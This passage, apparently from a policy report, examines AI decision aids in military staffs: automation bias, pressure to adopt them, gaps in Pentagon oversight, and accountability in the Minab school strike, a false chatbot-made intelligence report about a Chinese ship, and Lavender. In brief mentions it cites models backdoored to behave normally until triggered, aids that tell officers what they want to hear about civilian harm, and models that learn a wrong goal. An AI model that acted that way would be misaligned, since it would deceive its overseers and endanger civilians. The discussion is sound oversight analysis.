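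Skill loss would lower *w*, because officers need the same knowledge to catch an aid's error as to do the job themselves. It would also lower their unaided accuracy, which a headquarters depends on when the enemy cuts its network, and this second loss would stay hidden until the system failed.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Holding people accountable for accuracy seems to reduce the errors they make with automated aids. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people using a reliable but imperfect aid in a simulated flying task made errors of omission and commission, and monitored their instruments less well than people with no aid. In a follow-up, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The kind of accountability mattered, and a headquarters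 that judges its targeting cell by decisions per hour would be rewarding speed rather than accuracy. Simulated instruments also show whether a decision was right, while officers may never find out whether they were right to strike a suspected command post.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined money with feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, against 20.0 percent in the comparison group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2 against 87.6 percent. General distrust would have made them follow correct answers less often too, so this is the right kind of improvement. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because these participants received both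 money and feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated. In war, feedback is often late, ambiguous or missing.

Warnings and explanations are less dependable. The Australian trainees knew that labels could be wrong, and they may have ignored correct labels as well as incorrect ones. In the Israeli research, more information made people more willing to accept the software's targets, which helps only if the targets are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the best designs make users check the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

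Another possible remedy is for officers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as participants did in the West Point experiment. The cadets' low error rate does not prove that this works, because everyone in the experiment answered first, including the public. It would also take time, which commanders hope to save, so a staff could reserve it for decisions that are hard to undo, such as a strike near civilians.

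Training exercises could give officers the feedback that war does not. Instructors could make the aid give some wrong recommendations and miss some targets, count how often officers catch these errors, and show them the results. Each unit would then have its own figures for *c* and *w*, including for the errors of omission that the West Point experiment could not measure. The planted errors would have to be rare and believable, because officers who expect an error in every other recommendation will be more watchful than they would be after the aid had gone a month without a mistake.

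## Can officers decline to use AI, and who checks it?

American service members have been told to use AI every day, but the instructions are vague, and at least one person ignored them without apparent trouble. A commander whose staffing or deadlines are based on having an AI aid has much less freedom to do without it. The checks on AI aids also have more gaps than the Air Force's checks on the supply of go pills. The Pentagon office that oversees AI is also responsible for spreading its use, and nobody outside that office's chain of command clearly has the power to take an aid away from a unit.

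### What service members have to do

According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers on 9 December 2025. It advertised GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to nearly everyone in the department. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the force that he expected every member to log in, learn the tool and start using it in their work immediately. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and doing research among the suggested uses. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* adds planning and logistics, which are closer to a commander's work.

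A month later Hegseth issued a strategy to make the Defense Department, which he calls the Department of War, an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a system does what its users intend. He told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI will have their budgets reviewed. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decisions from campaign planning to strikes.

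The strategy has no rule about appraising individuals. Its rewards and penalties apply to programmes, exercises and suppliers, though an officer who runs an exercise has an interest in protecting its budget.

Training has lagged behind these instructions. The Department of War offered free classes when it launched GenAI.mil, but a week later DefenseScoop's sources knew of no formal training or full guide. One defence official said that the chatbot drew on stored web pages by default, and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turns this off. In November 2026 the Pentagon made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). In December, a year after Hegseth told everyone to start using AI, a Pentagon training board was still working on "very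 basic" requirements for personnel (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

The British Ministry of Defence's main directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires teams to assess the ethical risks of the systems they develop and use, and gives named senior officers responsibility for AI in their part of the organisation. It does not require every soldier to use a chatbot daily. But comparing this safety directive with an American plan to accelerate AI use exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because Britain also wants its forces to adopt AI quickly.

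### Declining in practice

Pressure to use AI can come from an order, a penalty, colleagues or a workload that assumes the tool, as it did with go pills. Hegseth's message is close to an order. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that earlier AI programmes had felt more optional. But the message names no task, so an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy an email has complied and can still plan an operation by hand. The message also does not require anyone to accept what the chatbot produces. An anonymous Pentagon source cited in Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* described a list of dos and don'ts that barred staff from using the tool for targeting or threat decisions "without human validation".

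A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that he would not use GenAI.mil until someone explained which tasks it was for, and added, "I don't feel forced to use it." He spoke anonymously within about ten days of the launch and before the January strategy, so his experience may not hold for late 2026. It does show that some people felt free to ignore the original instruction.

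Colleagues can encourage officers to use AI or discourage them from it. An infantry corporal who used the chatbot to write his company's standing procedures received "a lot of kudos". He also said that some older leaders reminded him of teachers who warn pupils not to use Wikipedia, and that he would not like to see his own leaders let AI make their decisions. A young officer in that company might feel encouraged to use AI for drafting but embarrassed to admit using it for planning.

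The number of users has grown quickly. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, put it at 1.5 million in June 2026. By September, more than 2 million people were using the site in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is about two thirds of the department's three million personnel. But a count of users includes people who asked only one question, and some insiders see little change in how staffs work.

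Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that the Pentagon's typical staff officers do essentially the same work as their predecessors did in 1996 or even 1956, producing charts, papers and briefings. Canter, who has done that job, wants more automation and so has a reason to stress how little there is. AFCEA, a defence technology association, quotes an official from the Pentagon's AI office who found it "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go". These accounts and the user figures can both be right if people use chatbots for odd jobs but not for the main steps of staff work. In that case most officers could still do without AI, whatever Hegseth's message requires.

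### When the workload assumes the tool

Officers lose the freedom to decline AI when a headquarters changes its staffing to suit the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 analysts can each check 4 possible targets an hour by hand, or 240 in all. An AI aid lets each analyst check 12, so the headquarters cuts the team to 20 and still checks 240. If the commander then doubts the aid and switches it off, the remaining analysts can properly check only 80 targets an hour. To keep checking 240, they would have to spend 5 minutes on each target instead of the 15 it needs.

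This commander is allowed to work without AI, but would then have to strike less often, ask a superior for more people or accept hurried checks. The F-15 squadron that "just had to have" go pills in the Gulf War was in a similar position. A headquarters could likewise come to depend on software without anyone deciding that it should.

The 18th Airborne Corps may be close to this point. If its small targeting cell really does work that once took a far larger staff, the cell could not do that work manually at the same pace without many more people. The Pentagon is also building GenAI.mil into the routines of the corps and the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

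Staff cuts can have the same effect even when they are unrelated to AI. Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025, nine months before GenAI.mil appeared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects of its civilian job cuts, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Without such a review, nobody can say which offices still have enough people to do their work without AI. Hale describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress and quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", which suggests that they may have had too much to do.

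Shorter deadlines are harder to resist than smaller staffs, because they often come from outside the unit. People in the Air Force's third planning experiment needed about 19 minutes to draft courses of action. If a higher headquarters gets used to the software and starts to expect plans in five minutes, a staff working by hand will miss the deadline. Canter warns that uneven automation will leave teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds. Every office waiting for a slow team's work would put pressure on it, even if the team's own commander distrusted the software.

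A commander can find out how dependent a staff has become on an AI aid by making them work without it for part of an exercise. The January strategy does not prevent this, since an exercise that runs the same problem with and without AI still incorporates AI. But an officer worried about the exercise's budget may prefer to leave the software on throughout.

### What the rules on human control cover

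Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapon systems, including crewed and remotely operated armed platforms, but not AI aids in a headquarters. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing rules for AI.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would probably bring systems such as Maven under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update, which could clarify the rules for drones but still leave AI aids uncovered.

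In section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress provided for a Pentagon team to assess AI models and develop a standard way of doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing in the meantime, because commanders are already using the aids. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the next year's bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval alone does not make them law.

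For AI aids, the requirement for human involvement comes mostly from general policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2022 Pentagon plan that calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI systems. That phrase does not specify a minimum time for a decision or what the officer must check. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

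The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 are vaguer still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer examines the evidence for each strike, approves a list of 300 targets or sets the minimum score for the software's targets to go forward. Both governments could therefore keep the promise while giving officers very different roles.

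### Checking an AI aid as a flight surgeon checks a pill

Flight surgeons gave out a drug that researchers had tested on pilots. The nearest equivalent for military equipment is testing by the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He projected that this would save $300 million a year. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its list that year, so the cut raised the load per civilian post from about 1.4 programmes to nearly 6. In February 2026 it was watching only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programmes.

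GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. These findings concern weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about AI aids, but they suggest that the office has little capacity to take on several hundred pieces of software as well.

Even thorough testing can miss faults in an AI model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. They also warn that an aid may give officers the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Testers would notice this only by comparing the aid's estimates with known outcomes.

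Go pills also needed approval for each mission. CSET recommends something similar for AI aids, with commanders setting the time, place and circumstances in which their staff may use one. In practice, oversight varies. GAO asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI system each. Nine had set up an oversight body or taken steps towards one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the principles of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. Ten systems are too few to represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026.

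The equivalent of a pilot's trial dose on the ground is a test of the officer and the software together. CSET wants people involved in lethal operations to pass an examination before they use an AI aid. The "very basic" training requirements still being prepared in December 2026 fall far short of that.

AI updates pose a problem that flight surgeons hardly had, because a 5 mg tablet from a new batch acts like one from the old batch. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A newer model will often be better, and keeping an old one has risks too. But that pace would make it hard for units to recertify regularly, as CSET proposes. If recertifying a unit took three months and its supplier released a new model every two, the unit would always be using a model it hadn't been certified on.

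Monitoring, the weakest part of the go-pill programme, may be weak for AI aids too. Three of GAO's ten respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, EconoTimes reports. The Marine Corps told GAO that its Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where staffs do much of their targeting. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' private models. Unlike a pill, software can automatically record every recommendation and reply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such logs.

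Doctors did not let pilots take the pill again if they had reacted badly to it. For AI aids, CSET proposes that each unit appoint a Responsible AI officer to record the software's faults and users' mistakes and report them up the chain of command, much as safety officers report accidents. The records would need to include near misses, such as a wrong target that an analyst caught, because near misses are far more common than strikes on the wrong target and show the same faults earlier.

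### Who could withhold an aid?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the obvious candidate to stop a unit from using an unsafe aid, but it describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the office has the main responsibility for both deploying AI across the department and overseeing its responsible use. Within the office, the Responsible AI Division is responsible for testing and monitoring systems and also for "streamlining" regulatory barriers.

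The Pentagon's argument for combining the two jobs is that officers adopt tools faster when they have good reason to trust them. That argument works when test results are good, but when the results justify a six-month delay, an office whose success depends on rapid adoption has a reason to try to avoid it.

The Pentagon's AI oversight office is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. That is one person for every 126 AI uses the Pentagon had counted, although the military services do much of the checking themselves. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations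 to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

Oversight is no more independent higher up the chain. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth told the same under secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not in a statute. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". That could mean speeding up tests rather than skipping them, but the board's power seems broad enough to let it waive the Pentagon's own guidance on AI.

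AI suppliers can refuse some uses of their models, unlike drug companies, which can't control how their tablets are used once a doctor has them. Hegseth has also moved to end that power of refusal, by ordering that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". In October 2026, Anthropic was still fighting in court against being labelled a supply-chain risk.

That leaves the unit's commander, who can tell the staff to close the program but may not have enough people to work without it. With stimulants, a flight surgeon belonged to the same unit and felt some of the same pressure, but could refuse a pilot the tablets on medical grounds. The closest counterpart would be CSET's Responsible AI officer. CSET would have that officer share information, reduce risks and report incidents, but does not propose letting the officer withdraw the AI aid.

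## Who answers when a decision made with AI goes wrong?

So far, hardly anyone has answered publicly when a decision made with AI went wrong. American missiles killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school in February 2026. By late September, the Pentagon had neither published its investigation nor announced any punishment. War crimes law may not cover such cases, because it usually requires intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly believes a wrong label on a screen may have neither. Military law can still punish carelessness, and several people seem to have had a chance to correct the school's file before the strike.

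### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 150 to 175. At least 123 were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

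The missiles were almost certainly American, though the United States has not officially accepted responsibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only a few US allies have Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

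Out-of-date data is the best-supported explanation, since several news organisations heard it from officials. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, across from a naval base that was apparently the real target. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. Yet the target coding that reached Central Command from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, according to people who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026). Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes this failure.

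Maven's role is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its wide use in the campaign, but that use does not show that Maven put the school on the target list. Bloomberg's sources said it had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame. Early reports suggested that a chatbot chose the target, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that Claude or a similar program apparently played no decisive part.

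Other accounts blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Those warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

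The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg could both be true, because the platform may have warned that files were old without detecting that one of the buildings was now a school. But the fault differs between them. Staff who dismissed a warning knowingly took a risk, while staff who saw no warning and believed that the software checked for stale data made a mistake that better training could have prevented.

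Bloomberg also reported that Hegseth's cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Meanwhile, staff were finalising targets for a campaign that hit more than 1,000 on its first day. The strike probably had several causes, and fixing any one of them might have prevented it. A correct database entry would probably have kept the school off the target list. A civilian-harm officer, another hour or a program that compared satellite images might have done the same. An inquiry that found one of these failures would not clear the people responsible for the others.

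The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. None of these accounts mentions a reprimand, a dismissal or a charge. The American military announced its main findings on the Tarnak Farm bombing within about ten weeks of the incident.

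Central Command changed its software long before it explained the strike. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more public information on civilian activity and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the military's master databases. An analyst who sees a flag must get the data's owner to fix the entry, or the error may recur.

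The upgrade suggests that the old version lacked a useful check, but not that Palantir had promised one. Erfan treats it as close to an admission by Palantir, but American courts generally refuse to accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because accepting it would discourage repairs.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces nearly boarded the ship because of it. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Everything public about the case comes from CNN's unnamed sources, so the many later articles do not independently confirm it.

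Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent the report out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the ship was carrying.

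Unnamed officials caught the mistake shortly before the planned boarding, when armed personnel were preparing to go aboard and military aircraft were already in the air. They looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it, and the military called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). What prompted them to look is not public. If a rule required a final check of the intelligence before any boarding, it should catch similar errors in future, but the military was lucky if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious.

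The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst's rough notes carry signs of doubt, such as question marks and gaps, but a finished report in the standard format looks like the reports officers have learned to rely on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their data are. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

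The analyst had information from the manifest and could presumably have compared it with the chatbot's answer, which is a good reason to hold the analyst partly responsible. But other people handled the report before it reached a boarding team. If the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, each reader would have known what to check.

### Lavender

The Israeli case concerns a policy more than a single mistake. *+972 Magazine* reported that early in the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets chosen by Lavender, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Keating repeats both findings. The magazine relied on unnamed intelligence officers, who said the army had approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of its choices. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software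 as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

Kahn and colleagues reply that operators were applying confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, the commanders are more responsible, because they would have known roughly how often the system was wrong.

An invented example shows how much the commanders who approved the policy would have been deciding. Suppose Lavender picks 1,000 people and is right about 900 of them. An officer who looks at one name sees a 90 percent chance that the person is a militant. A commander who approves the policy can expect about 100 wrong names, though he cannot tell which ones. If a longer check would catch half of those errors, skipping it leaves 50 more people wrongly on the list than there would otherwise be, and the officer who spends 20 seconds on each name did not decide to skip it.

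### Tracing each decision back

The table shows who filled each role in the three cases, as far as press reports reveal it.

| Role | Minab | Chinese ship | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Defense Intelligence Agency | Special Operations Command Pacific, among others | Israeli intelligence |
| Developer | Palantir, with the Pentagon's Maven office | Not public | Israeli military intelligence |
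| Tester | Not public | Not public | Staff who reportedly checked a sample |
| Official who approved the system | Pentagon leaders | Not public | Commanders who reportedly accepted its error rate |
| Analyst | Central Command's targeting staff | One analyst at Special Operations Command | Staff who approved individual names |
| Commander | Cooper and the officers under him | Whoever ordered the boarding | Officers who authorised the strikes |

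At Minab, the data owner has the most obvious questions to answer. But The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information. If the agency had updated its entry and Central Command was using an old copy, much of the fault would shift to Central Command. Many officers would also have shared the job of verifying the target.

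Palantir can fairly deny blame for a wrong database entry that it neither wrote nor controlled. Its defence is weaker on what users expected the software to do. If its manuals or trainers led staff to believe that Maven checked for stale intelligence, Palantir helped create their false confidence. If staff assumed this on their own, their command should have corrected them. To judge the testers, it would help to know whether anyone ever loaded a file with an outdated label and watched what Maven did with it. The Pentagon's main testing office had lost most of its civilian posts the year before.

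In March, after the strike, the Pentagon officials who had approved Maven made it a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding. In the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A full pause would have disrupted the war effort, because Maven supported nearly all of some 13,500 American strikes and its users also relied on it to check targets. A narrower rule could have stopped strikes on buildings whose files were old until someone had looked at recent imagery.

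Whoever sets the pace of the work also bears some responsibility. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up with them. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that forces use such software mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Witnesses at the September congressional hearing that Oliverio covered had a similar doubt about human approval. An analyst who has too little time to check a target can hardly bear all the blame for approving it. The officer who set the deadline, knowing how many analysts there were, should answer for much of it.

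### When a mistake is not a war crime

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge, which make up the mental element of a crime. Article 32 excuses a person whose mistake about the facts removes that element. An officer who orders a missile fired at what he believes is a naval barracks intends to attack a barracks, not civilians. Even a careless mistake can excuse him, although judges will be slower to believe that a foolish mistake was honest.

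Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is criminally liable if he knew, or should have known, that his forces were committing crimes or about to commit them, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. If the analyst and the officer who approved the strike both honestly believed the software's label, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. In that case, both the subordinates and the commander escape criminal liability, even if the commander had set a pace that made such mistakes likely.

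However, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could satisfy the mental element for attacks on civilians. Under that standard, the warnings that CNN's sources described would be central, because an officer who dismisses a warning that a file is old has consciously accepted a risk. Jurisdiction is another obstacle, since neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. A UN mission has nevertheless found grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran, and Erfan reports that the UN considers Minab a likely example.

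Lavender raises a harder legal question, because commanders reportedly knew the error rate. Article 30 also treats people as intending a consequence if they are aware it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who expects 100 wrong names in 1,000 is aware that his forces will attack people who are not militants. The defence would reply that every strike was aimed at someone who was probably a militant, and that human analysts make mistakes too. That reply is stronger if the human error rate was similar and the staff made the checks that time allowed, but much weaker if a few more minutes per name would have removed many of the errors.

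Ordinary military law also covers lesser degrees of fault. An American service member can commit dereliction of duty through simple neglect, and involuntary manslaughter through more serious negligence. The Air Force charged the Tarnak Farm pilots with both offences. In practice, the penalties for mistaken strikes have often been mild. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

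The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, and a state that fails to do so can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Feasibility depends partly on the tools available. Now that Maven can flag inconsistent intelligence, a state that skips this check before its next strike will find it harder to argue that the check was impracticable.

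### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave a "responsibility gap". Their makers and users cannot fully predict what such machines will do, so it seems unfair to hold those people responsible. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He thought a robot might kill unlawfully without anyone who could fairly be blamed, because programmers could not foresee a learning weapon's choices, commanders could not control them, and nobody can punish a machine.

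Responsibility can be unclear even when a person approves each decision made with an AI aid. That person may know only what the software shows, while the developer knows nothing about the particular target. If the decision goes wrong, each can point to a check the other was supposed to make.

The usual reply is that people chose the system, its data, its thresholds and the time available for checking. The three cases mostly support this reply, because the kind of error was foreseeable in each. Military planners have always had to deal with old maps, chatbots were notorious for false statements well before 2026, and the Israeli army reportedly had an estimate of Lavender's error rate. People could have seen that some check was necessary without predicting the particular school, ship or person. Responsibility in these cases seems spread among many people rather than absent. Large organisations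 have long had this problem, and an inquiry can deal with it by dividing the blame.

Some failures could still leave no one clearly responsible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that learn a slightly wrong goal in training, such as preferring targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. If a fault like that passed every reasonable test and no careful user could have noticed it, it would be hard to blame anyone for the first disaster it caused. Anyone who then kept using the model unchanged would be to blame for a second.

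The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicts instead that the human operator of an automated system will take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by absorbing the blame, protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

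Tarnak Farm fits Elish's pattern because the announced penalties fell on the two pilots and not on the officers who had approved the drug and the schedule. The Chinese ship may fit it too, because the public account traces the error to one analyst and does not name anyone who passed the report on. No one, operator or otherwise, has publicly taken the blame for the Minab strike, and an organisation that has not accepted responsibility does not yet need anyone to absorb the blame. Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. The analyst who sent out a chatbot's conclusion as an official finding made a serious mistake, even if others let it spread.

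Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates a target or recommends lethal force. This would stop officials from blaming one another, but it could also create the crumple zone that Elish describes if the person named were a captain on the night shift. That person would need the authority to refuse the strike, demand more time and stop using the software. Naming someone should not end inquiries into the data, the staffing or the schedule.

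### Records an inquiry would need

To work out what part an AI aid played, investigators have to reconstruct both what the software did and what people did with it. Besides the logs mentioned earlier, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for readable records of a model's reasoning. The three cases suggest a longer list:

- the exact version of the software and any AI model, with a copy of the data as they stood at the time;
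- what each officer saw on the screen, including the age of the sources and any warnings;
- who dismissed a warning, when, and for what reason;
- every prompt and reply, if anyone used a chatbot, and each draft of the resulting report;
- who approved the thresholds, staffing and deadlines, and which test results they had seen.

With the first of these, investigators could rerun the software. For Minab, they could restore the database as it was on 27 February, correct the entry for the school, and see whether it dropped off the target list. They could then restore the old entry and see whether Maven's new checks caught the error. For the ship, they could give the chatbot the same cargo information a hundred times, since its answers may vary. If it made the same mistake 90 times, almost any analyst would have received the wrong answer, and whoever approved the chatbot for such work would have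 more to explain. If it made the mistake twice, the analyst was unlucky but still should have checked the answer.

Rerunning the software cannot show what the people would have done without it. To estimate that, investigators could give the Minab file to other analysts who had not followed the news, with the same deadline and the same stale label, and let a randomly chosen half use Maven. If the analysts with Maven approved the school much more often, the software probably contributed to the error. If both groups approved it equally often, the label and the deadline would be better explanations. The experiment could give only a probability that Maven contributed to the original decision.

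A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than a rerun, because its explanation can differ from what produced its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore suggest that the Pentagon require suppliers to provide faithful records of a model's reasoning and to state the limits of what they can explain.

A simpler record, a log of warnings, could settle the main dispute about Minab. It would show whether a warning appeared on the school's file, who saw it, and how long that person looked at the file before approving the strike. If the targeting platform kept such a log, the Pentagon's investigators may already know whether CNN's sources were right.

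## Where does the comparison between a drug and an AI aid break down?

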